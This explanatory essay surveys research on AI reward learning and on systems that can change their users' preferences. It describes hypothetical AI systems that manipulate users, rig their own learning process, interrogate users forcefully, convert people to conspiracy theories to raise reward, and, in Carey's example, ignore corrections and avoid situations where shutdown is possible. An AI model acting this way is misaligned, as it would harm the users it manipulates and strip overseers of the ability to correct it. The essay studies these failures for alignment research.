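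The same idea works for any learning process. Designers choose a fixed safe policy, π_safe, and define the correct reward function as the one that the process would have learned if the agent had followed it:

P(R | μ) = Σ P(h | π_safe, μ) P(R | h),

where the sum runs over complete histories. The right-hand side doesn't mention what the agent actually does, so the new process is uninfluenceable. *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards* (2017) describes earlier attempts to make an agent's reward depend on an event without giving the agent a motive to influence that event.

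Armstrong and colleagues tested the counterfactual version on a small grid. The agent starts with money one square to its north, a stethoscope one square south, its father one square west and its mother two squares east. The money is worth 10 under the banker function, the stethoscope is worth 1 under the doctor function, and each move reduces the reward by 0.1. The ordinary agent adopts the function named by the first parent it visits, and gives both functions equal weight if it visits neither. For the counterfactual agent, the fixed policy is to walk east to the mother, so the correct function is the one she would name. The table gives the reward for the best behaviour each agent learned.

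| What the agent believes about the parents | What the ordinary agent does | Its reward by its own reckoning | Its reward by the mother's answer | Counterfactual agent's reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother says "banker", father says "doctor" | Asks the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both say "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each is equally likely to say either | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
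| They agree, but the agent doesn't know on what | Asks the father and obeys him | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

When the mother would say "banker", the ordinary agent wastes four moves getting an answer it already knows, because its reward function changes only when it hears the answer. When both parents would say "doctor", it avoids them, because it can keep counting the money at half its banker value as long as it doesn't ask. When the parents answer independently, it asks the father because he is closer. His answer differs from the mother's half the time, and the agent then fetches the wrong object for a reward of −0.3.

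But the mother's answer is correct only because the designers chose a policy that walks east. If they had chosen one that walks west, the father's answer would be correct, and the ordinary agent would have been right to ask him. The experiment shows that the counterfactual agent doesn't manipulate a standard, but it gives no reason to prefer the mother's advice to the father's.

For Ana, the fixed policy might be to supply an ordinary cookbook. The assistant would score her dinners by the ratings she would have given after six months with the book. Six months of mockery can't affect those ratings. This approach requires only a fact about what she would have entered, or at least about how likely each rating would have been, and not that she had a true value for the lasagne.

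This fact is hidden too. Everitt and colleagues describe both constructions as making the reward function a latent variable outside the agent's influence, but the counterfactual version needs only a latent report, whereas direct learning needs a latent value. With the counterfactual version, designers also don't have to specify a likelihood if the process that produces Ana's ratings is stable and would work the same way with the cookbook as with the assistant. The assistant can then learn that process from experience and predict what she would have said.

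The prediction may be difficult. Giving cookbooks to other people would show how they rate lasagne, but Ana can't spend the same six months both with and without the assistant. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, treat counterfactual reward functions as one case of a wider method that scores an agent as though some vulnerable part of the world had developed under a trusted baseline policy. They point out that, beyond a single time step, the method depends on effects that experiments can't determine without further assumptions.

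They also simulated a recommendation system whose users become more interested in the topics it shows them. When they scored the system as though users' tastes had developed under random recommendations, the users' actual tastes changed more slowly but didn't stop changing. Even random recommendations caused some change. The counterfactual objective likewise removes the assistant's reason to mock Ana, but her tastes may still drift as a side effect of ordinary meals.

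### When the question makes the preference

In the experiment by Lichtenstein and Slovic, many people chose the safe bet but put a higher price on the long shot. Suppose an assistant places bets for someone like this and finds it easier to earn reward by satisfying a preference for long shots. If it accepts whatever answer it gets, it will ask the person to price the bets instead of choosing between them. As with the parents who disagree, the assistant can determine the answer by choosing which question to ask.

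A direct learner needs a model of how each answer relates to the person's value. Suppose the prices suggest that the long shot is worth 1 point more, and the choices suggest that it is worth 1 point less. If the designers assume that choices are accurate and prices biased, the assistant will learn a gap of −1. If they trust prices, it will learn +1, and if they assume the two are equally biased in opposite directions, it will learn 0. More answers would make it more confident in whichever number followed from the designers' assumption. If the person had no ranking of the bets before the question, all three numbers are estimates of a gap that doesn't exist, and the designers couldn't tell this from the calculation.

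Designers could instead let θ* describe the whole pattern, including how the person's answers depend on the question. That pattern is a real fact about the person, and the assistant could learn it, but it would not know from the pattern which bet to place.

The counterfactual version handles this case more easily. If the fixed policy always asks people to choose, the correct answer is the safe bet, and the assistant gains nothing by asking for a price. The same policy could take Ana through the facts about lasagne and curry in a set order, so the assistant couldn't get a convenient weight for health by talking about flavour. The designers' wording now has the influence that the assistant's had before. Letting their wording settle the answer is reasonable if everyone knows the rule and can object to it, but it would be misleading to say that this reveals what Ana really wants. Designers who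 didn't want one wording to decide the result could have the fixed policy pick among several at random, as the AI picked between the guards.

### Gathering information by force

Both kinds of agent still have a motive to learn, which is usually an advantage. In the grid with the rocks and diamonds, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as it can. An agent unsure what people want may also avoid side effects that would be bad under some of the values it considers possible, since it has to plan for all of them.

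But the motive to learn can be too strong. Suppose Ana's assistant doesn't know which of two diets suits her. The right one is worth 9 points a day to her and the wrong one 5, so guessing yields 7 on average. Knowing the answer would add 2 points a day, or 730 over a year. If the assistant counted an unpleasant hour of questioning as a loss of 20 points, it would question her for up to 36 hours if it needed that long to get the answer.

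Everitt and colleagues give the example of an agent that forcefully interrogates its user. They show that, under their assumptions, a direct learner influences people's reports only to make them more informative about the intended reward function, and a counterfactual agent only to learn what the reward function would have been. Neither result limits the methods the agent can use to do this. If Ana's reward function gives enough weight to being left in peace, an agent that knows this will restrain itself. But at the start it may not know how much this matters to her, and questioning her is one way to find out.

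If a preference is constructed, interrogation could also create the answer it was meant to reveal. Someone who has to defend a choice between curry and lasagne for an hour may end up with a firm view they didn't have at the start. A direct learner whose model assumes the view already existed would conclude that the interrogation had revealed it.

### Ignoring a genuine correction

An agent that treats instructions as evidence can decide that an instruction is poor evidence. This is useful if Ana presses the wrong button. But suppose the assistant assumes that people exaggerate their worries about food. When Ana tells it to stop serving lasagne because her doctor has found a heart problem, it may discount the request as an exaggeration.

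Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example of this going badly. A system can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky one worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability, and only the person knows which. In 10% of cases, a programmer's sign error makes the system value the risky action at 2 or 54 instead. Both are more than 1, so the faulty system takes the risky action whatever the person tells it. In 5% of cases it therefore loses 50 points, which lowers the average result by 2.5. No outcome is worth more than 2, so the other cases can't make up for this loss, and the person would do better not to use the system. Adding a shutdown instruction worth 0 doesn't help, because the faulty system always values the risky action above 0.

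If the designers hard-code obedience to the shutdown instruction, the person can ask for the safe action and shut the system down if it disobeys. This strategy is worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty system will avoid situations in which shutdown is possible if it can, and the average is then negative again.

Earlier theorems had suggested that direct learners would defer to people, but Carey points out that those theorems assumed the system's beliefs about the reward function were correct. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a CIRL agent will shut down whenever a vigilant person would ask it to, provided that certain conditions hold, including that people never ask for shutdown needlessly and that the agent knows what they have observed. Ana's assistant would not meet the second of these conditions if it had never seen the doctor's letter.

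*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) argues, more optimistically, that an agent which cares about people's preferences will treat a shutdown request as a credible signal of those preferences, and so is unlikely to be indifferent to disobeying it. This is plausible if the agent interprets the signal correctly. But Carey's faulty system can have accurate beliefs about the fact known only to the person and still disobey, because it applies the wrong reward function to that fact.

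A counterfactual agent can ignore corrections for a different reason. Suppose the assistant introduces Ana to curry and she then asks for it every week. With only the cookbook, she would never have tried curry, so the reward function she would have had gives no weight to her request. The assistant can therefore ignore the request even though it understands her perfectly well.

Armstrong and colleagues warn that a learning process that people can modify while it runs, for instance to correct it when it goes wrong, will almost certainly be riggable, because the agent may be able to influence the modification. Everitt and colleagues suggest combining uninfluenceable learning with the TI-ignoring approach. The agent would plan as if its learning process would never change, so it would have no reason to resist a replacement, and people could switch it to a process that returned the present reward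 function.

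## Objectives for people whose values the agent can change

Suppose Ana has held several sets of values over the years and none of them is the true one. The designers of her assistant still have to decide which set to use when scoring her dinners. The objectives described so far each use one reward function, such as her present one or the one she would have had without the assistant. Carroll and colleagues instead model all the reward functions a person could come to have and compare eight ways of using them.

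### A decision process with several reward functions

Their model, the dynamic-reward decision process, adds a changing person to the ordinary Markov decision process. It consists of:

- a set of states s and a set of actions a
- a set of possible cognitive states θ, each covering whatever affects the person's judgements, including preferences, beliefs and moods
- a reward function R_θ(s, a, s′) for each θ
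- the probabilities T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) of the next state and the next θ, given the present ones and the agent's action.

The agent's actions can therefore change the person as well as the world. Any of the reward functions can score any step, even one where the person has a different θ. For example, a sober man may want his friends to take his car keys when he is drunk, though he will object at the time.

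Carroll and colleagues define a person's reward function under θ as whatever the best available method of reward learning would return for someone in that state. This definition doesn't assume a latent value. They doubt that people have a single true reward function, and argue that designers couldn't access it anyway, because they would need either a perfect model of human bias or people in a perfect condition to judge. The philosopher Roderick Firth thought that such a judge would have to be omniscient.

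A policy is optimal with respect to θ if it has the highest expected total of R_θ. A θ is reachable if it could arise under some policy. A process is normatively ambiguous if no policy is optimal with respect to every reachable θ. If Ana would want the same dinners whatever happened to her, the process would not be ambiguous, and the assistant could serve those dinners.

Treating θ as part of the state of the world and using one reward function for everything would not avoid the problem. Someone would have to write that function, and so decide how much it should count that Ana now enjoys a meal she would once have refused. Carroll and colleagues prove that any objective for a changing person can be rewritten as an ordinary decision process with a fixed reward, but someone has to choose the objective first.

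### Bob and the conspiracy theories

At each step, an AI system can either show Bob conspiracy theories, which makes him a conspiracy theorist, or do nothing, which leaves him as he naturally is or returns him to that state. Bob's two reward functions disagree completely:

| Who is judging | Doing nothing | Showing conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as he naturally is | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a conspiracy theorist | −100 | 100 |

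Each version of Bob would judge the other's life by his own row. The original Bob wouldn't want to see this material even if he became a believer, and the converted Bob would want to see it even if he stopped believing. No policy is best by both rows, so the process is normatively ambiguous.

A standard reinforcement learner maximises real-time reward, the total when each step is scored by the reward function in force at that step. The original Bob scores the first act of influence at −100, and the converted Bob scores each later one at +100.

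| Number of steps | Total if the system does nothing | Total if it always shows conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

A system that maximises real-time reward therefore converts Bob whenever it plans more than two steps ahead. The high later scores are psychologically plausible. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans talk with a chatbot that argued for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. Those who heard the case for the conspiracy rated the chatbot as more informative and collaborative, and reported more trust in AI, than those who heard the case against.

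Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for a person with two possible reward functions and a change that can't be undone. If the best average real-time reward is higher after the change than without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will cause the change. Planning less far ahead doesn't always help, though. A system that plans only one step ahead will serve clickbait, which pleases a reader at first and disappoints them later, while a system that plans further ahead may avoid it.

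A defender of real-time reward could say that if the numbers are right, converting Bob really is best. This assumes that we can add up rewards across time and compare the scores of different versions of Bob. The second assumption is doubtful if the scores come from asking each version what he thinks. Over ten steps, the original Bob could prevent his conversion by scoring it at −801 instead of −100, which would lower the total to 99, one point less than for doing nothing. The converted Bob could respond by raising each of his nine scores from 100 to 101, for a total of 108. Neither has a reason to stop exaggerating, and the model gives us no way to tell which scores are honest.

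If the system scores everything by Bob's initial reward function instead, it leaves him alone if he starts out unconverted. But if he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to keep showing him the material. If he lost interest by chance, the system would convert him again, because his initial function still gives that 100 points. Carroll and colleagues call this reward lock-in.

### Eight objectives

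Two more of their examples help show how the objectives differ. In the first, adapted from a case by the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek badly wants to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. He does nothing about it, but an AI assistant could motivate him. Once he is a poet, he hates it and scores each step at −10. The second example is the reader who enjoys clickbait until it makes them disillusioned with everything the system recommends. The table gives the best policy under each objective.

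| Objective | What scores each step | Bob, if he starts unconverted | Derek | The reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person's reward function at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | News, except at the last step |
| Final reward | The function at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step | News |
| Initial reward | The function at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
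| Myopic reward | The function at that step, with no planning beyond it | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Natural shifts reward | The functions the person would have had if the system had done nothing | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Clickbait |
| Constrained real-time reward | The function at that step, but the system may not alter how the person's functions develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |
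| Privileged reward | One function that the designers choose | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice | Depends on the choice |
| ParetoUD | Every reachable function, each with a veto | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | News |

Real-time, final, initial and myopic reward all use a reward function the person actually has at some point. Final reward leaves the most room for influence, because only the person's values at the end count. With Bob, it favours conversion even if the system has a single step, because the converted Bob gives that step 100, whereas an unconverted Bob would give inaction 10. Carroll and colleagues think the usual training of chatbots on human feedback resembles this objective, because raters judge a reply after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. Recommendation systems that maximise clicks over time are closer to real-time reward.

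The initial reward objective fails Derek for a different reason. He starts out wanting to be a poet, so the system makes him one. This makes him miserable and he loses the ambition, but the system keeps him writing because his initial reward function still rates writing highly. Optimizing for a person's initial values can therefore lead them to abandon those values.

Natural shifts reward resembles the counterfactual version of uninfluenceable learning, but its baseline is inaction: it scores outcomes by the values the person would have had if the system had done nothing. This allows for natural change, so if Bob would have changed his mind anyway, the system uses his later opinions. But a reader who never saw clickbait would never have become disillusioned with it, so the system scores a year of clickbait as though every item were the first. The constrained objective avoids this by ruling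 out any policy that would change how the person's reward functions develop. In most of the examples, that leaves only inaction. It also rules out good influence, which is the purpose of a tutor or a therapist.

Privileged reward, which includes proposals to use idealised preferences, requires designers to choose a reward function. The results are good if they choose a good one, but Derek shows that the function can lead the system to change the person into someone who rejects it.

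The "UD" in the ParetoUD objective stands for "unambiguous desirability," which requires a policy to score at least as high as inaction under every reward function the person has or could come to have. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that it can't improve under one of these functions without making it worse under another. This makes the system cautious, because a score below inaction's under a single function can block a change that scores well under all the others. For Bob, each showing of a conspiracy theory loses 110 points under his original function, so the system does nothing.

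The veto can also let through influence that looks bad. In another of their examples, Charlie drinks one unit of water a day, wants to drink two, and scores his day at −1. He always drinks one unit less than he aims for. The AI can make him anxious about dehydration, so that he aims for three and drinks two. Every version of Charlie would rather he drank two units than one, so the policy passes. But the anxious Charlie scores his days at −5. The veto doesn't block this because each version judges only how much Charlie drinks, and none can object to becoming anxious.

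Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight objectives either risk undesirable influence or are too cautious to be practical. Their toy examples show that each objective can fail, but not how often it would. Some of the verdicts are debatable. They mark the poetry as undesirable, for instance, but a Derek who values achievement above happiness might thank the assistant for it. The researchers remain fairly hopeful, because people help each other in acceptable ways without a theory of which of a person's selves to serve.

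### The same numbers with a different story

Diana is tired. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out, which leaves her energised, or leave her alone, which keeps her tired. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. When energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, and she would want to be nudged even on days when she was tired.

The numbers are the same as Bob's, and the actions change Diana in the same way. Yet many people who would object to converting Bob would be happy for the trainer to nudge Diana. If they are right, no rule based only on the rewards and probabilities can give the correct answer in both cases, because it has to treat them identically. A rule that protects a person's original values would prevent Bob's conversion to conspiracy theories but also leave Diana inactive, and a rule that favors their later values would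 result in both changes.

A critic could reply that the model is incomplete, and that we judge the cases differently because we know facts it omits, such as that the conspiracy theories are false, that exercise is good for people, and that Diana probably wishes she were fitter. Carroll and colleagues accept that the argument depends partly on such omissions, but doubt that designers could include everything relevant for a system that deals with people's hobbies, travel and politics.

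The critic's reply seems right to me as far as it goes. The retelling shows that any fact about which of Bob's selves to trust isn't in the list of reward functions and the ways they change. It doesn't show that there is no such fact, just as the many pairs of planner and reward function don't show that Leo has no values. The missing information is of three kinds. The falsity of the conspiracy theories is a fact about the world, and it counts against trusting the converted Bob without anyone having to rank his values. Diana's wish to be fitter is a fact about Diana. The claim that exercise is good for her even if she never wants it is about welfare, and no record of her preferences could establish it.

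### Constraints on how a system may change people

*Constructive Alignment* tries to supply some of this missing information. Its authors, Max Kanwal and Caryn Tran, divide preferences into layers, from momentary wants through goals and identity to abstract values. The system tries to increase the person's well-being, but only by policies that satisfy five constraints, which they call meta-preferences:

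- **Inner coherence.** The system must not cause too much conflict between the layers.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person, as they are at the end, must not be too dissatisfied with what happened.
- **Bounded influence.** The person's preferences must stay close to what they would have been under a baseline policy.
- **Epistemic integrity.** The system must not be expected to increase factual errors in the beliefs behind the person's preferences.
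- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is about what the person wants, the more it should keep their options open.

Epistemic integrity rules out the system's influence on Bob, since the system would be making him believe falsehoods, but it allows the trainer to nudge Diana. The constraints can therefore distinguish two cases that look the same in the simpler model.

These constraints do less well against the assistant that mocked Ana's concern for her health. The mockery left her factual beliefs intact and her wants and values in agreement, and she ended up content with what happened. Reflective endorsement has the same weakness here as final reward, because it relies only on the judgment of the person the system has produced. The last constraint might help while the assistant is unsure what she wants, but the mockery makes her easier to predict. Preventing this kind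 of influence therefore depends mostly on the bounded influence constraint.

For that constraint, let π be the system's policy, π₀ the baseline and d a measure of distance. The gap at time t is

Δ(t) = d(E_π[θ_t], E_π₀[θ_t]),

where E_π[θ_t] is the preference state expected at time t under π. The gaps must add up to no more than a budget B, and none may exceed a limit δ_max. Kanwal and Tran intend δ_max to restrict how fast preferences change, but it restricts how far they get from the baseline. Suppose Ana would have kept a weight of 0.5 on health with a cookbook, and δ_max is 0.2. An assistant that cut the weight to 0.3 in a day and held it there would respect the limit. One that cut it by 0.01 a week would break the limit in week 21. The budget does favour gradual change, because an early gap counts for longer, but a real speed limit would have to compare each week with the one before.

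Δ also misses changes that cancel out on average. If the assistant tossed a coin and then pushed Ana's weight on health to either 0.1 or 0.9, the expected weight would still be 0.5 and Δ would be 0. Designers could fix this by comparing the full distribution of likely outcomes instead of the averages, but they would still have to choose the baseline, the budget and the limit. Kanwal and Tran acknowledge that their five constraints aren't uniquely correct, and that a no-intervention baseline is unsuitable in some cases, such as when a person's existing preferences come from addiction.

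The system still has to estimate a hidden target, true well-being, which includes both objective flourishing and the satisfaction of preferences. Preference satisfaction brings back the original difficulty, because the same course of events satisfies the preferences Bob has by then and frustrates his earlier ones. Objective flourishing is more robust, since heart disease would be bad for Ana whatever she came to think of it. But on this view, what lies behind her ratings is what is good for her rather than what she values, and her ratings are at best indirect evidence of that.

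### Whether meta-preferences can shift too

Kanwal and Tran take the term "meta-preference" from *Recognising the importance of preference change* (Franklin, Ashton and colleagues, 2022), which uses it for people's own preferences about what their preferences are or will be. The five constraints, by contrast, are the designers' rules about influence, and Ana might not share them. She might want rapid change, or prefer a rich inner conflict to coherence.

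A person's meta-preferences, unlike the size of a change, can distinguish welcome influence from unwelcome influence. Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, mention that one of them dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. That author would welcome a recommender that brought this about. People also have preferences about the method. Someone may be glad to learn to like mushrooms by cooking with them, but angry to discover that an app had used subliminal images. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a system could predict how a recommendation would change someone and ask permission first, much as film classifications warn viewers about a film's content.

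Meta-preferences don't automatically take priority over ordinary preferences, though. Franklin and colleagues point out that a weak meta-preference shouldn't override a strong ordinary preference, and that some people feel their true preferences emerge in emotional moments rather than in calm reflection. A preference for letting calm reflection decide is itself a meta-preference.

Meta-preferences can also change, though Ashton and Franklin think they are more stable than ordinary preferences. A burger restaurant across the road may change what someone wants for lunch without changing their wish to be healthy, but a chronic illness may change that wish. A recommender that had to respect meta-preferences could aim to change them first so that it would then be allowed to change the person's other preferences, though nobody knows how easy this would be.

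Suppose Ana's assistant must ask before it changes her tastes. It could spend the first three months persuading her that it is childish to be attached to one's present self, and then ask. Designers could prevent this by using the meta-preferences she had on the day she installed it. This applies the initial-reward objective to her meta-preferences instead of her tastes, and it has the same risk of lock-in if she began with a bad attitude towards change. It may still be better to hold her meta-preferences fixed than her tastes, because a wish about how one wants to be influenced leaves room for one's tastes to develop, and people can state such a wish in advance, as they do when they ask a friend to stop them from drinking.

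### How far AI moves opinions

All these objectives matter more if AI systems can change people a great deal. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view of an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an unmodified chatbot, and the third used an unmodified chatbot and then had a single, openly persuasive conversation.

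| Treatment | Shift in standard deviations | Equivalent shift on a yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of covert persuasion | 0.034 | 1 percentage point |
| One open conversation | 0.36 | 21 percentage points |

The covert result counts against the fear that an ordinary assistant will change its users' politics by slipping arguments into conversations. The researchers add that a chatbot can't force people into an openly persuasive conversation, so experiments that assign people to one probably overstate the danger to democracy. This is less reassuring for Ana, because she discusses food with her chatbot every week, while people may seldom raise an economic policy with one. The chatbot in the experiment also didn't learn from each user's ratings which approach worked on them.

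The effect of the open conversation fits with other evidence. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), AI systems persuaded people about British policies more than expert human persuaders did, in conversations that lasted a median of 14 minutes. They did this mainly by supplying more information faster, which suggests that they changed what people believed about the policies, but not necessarily what people wanted policies to achieve.

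A voter might judge a rise in the minimum wage only by its effect on the total income of low-paid workers. She believes it would add £100 million to their pay and cost them £120 million in lost jobs, so she opposes it. A chatbot persuades her that the losses would be only £60 million, and she now supports it. Her answer has changed as much as a yes-or-no answer can, but she still cares about the same thing. If the chatbot's figure was false, it has corrupted her opinion as the lie about calories corrupted Ana's rating, and a correct figure would return her to opposing the rise. Costello and colleagues found something similar with conspiracy theories, where later corrections reversed the effect of a chatbot's arguments.

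An agent can aim at what a person would want if better informed. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) point out in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* that this aim gives no guidance when a value itself changes, because the new preference is no better informed than the old one. Such a change can come from drift, a deliberate choice or a transforming experience.

An experimenter could test whether a persuasive conversation had changed the voter's values by asking her about policies that the chatbot never mentioned. If she had stopped caring about low-paid workers, she should also be less supportive of free training for them or cheaper bus fares, but if she had only revised her estimate of the job losses, those opinions should not change. The experimenter could also give her a fixed set of figures for an invented policy and see whether she weighed them as she had before the conversation.
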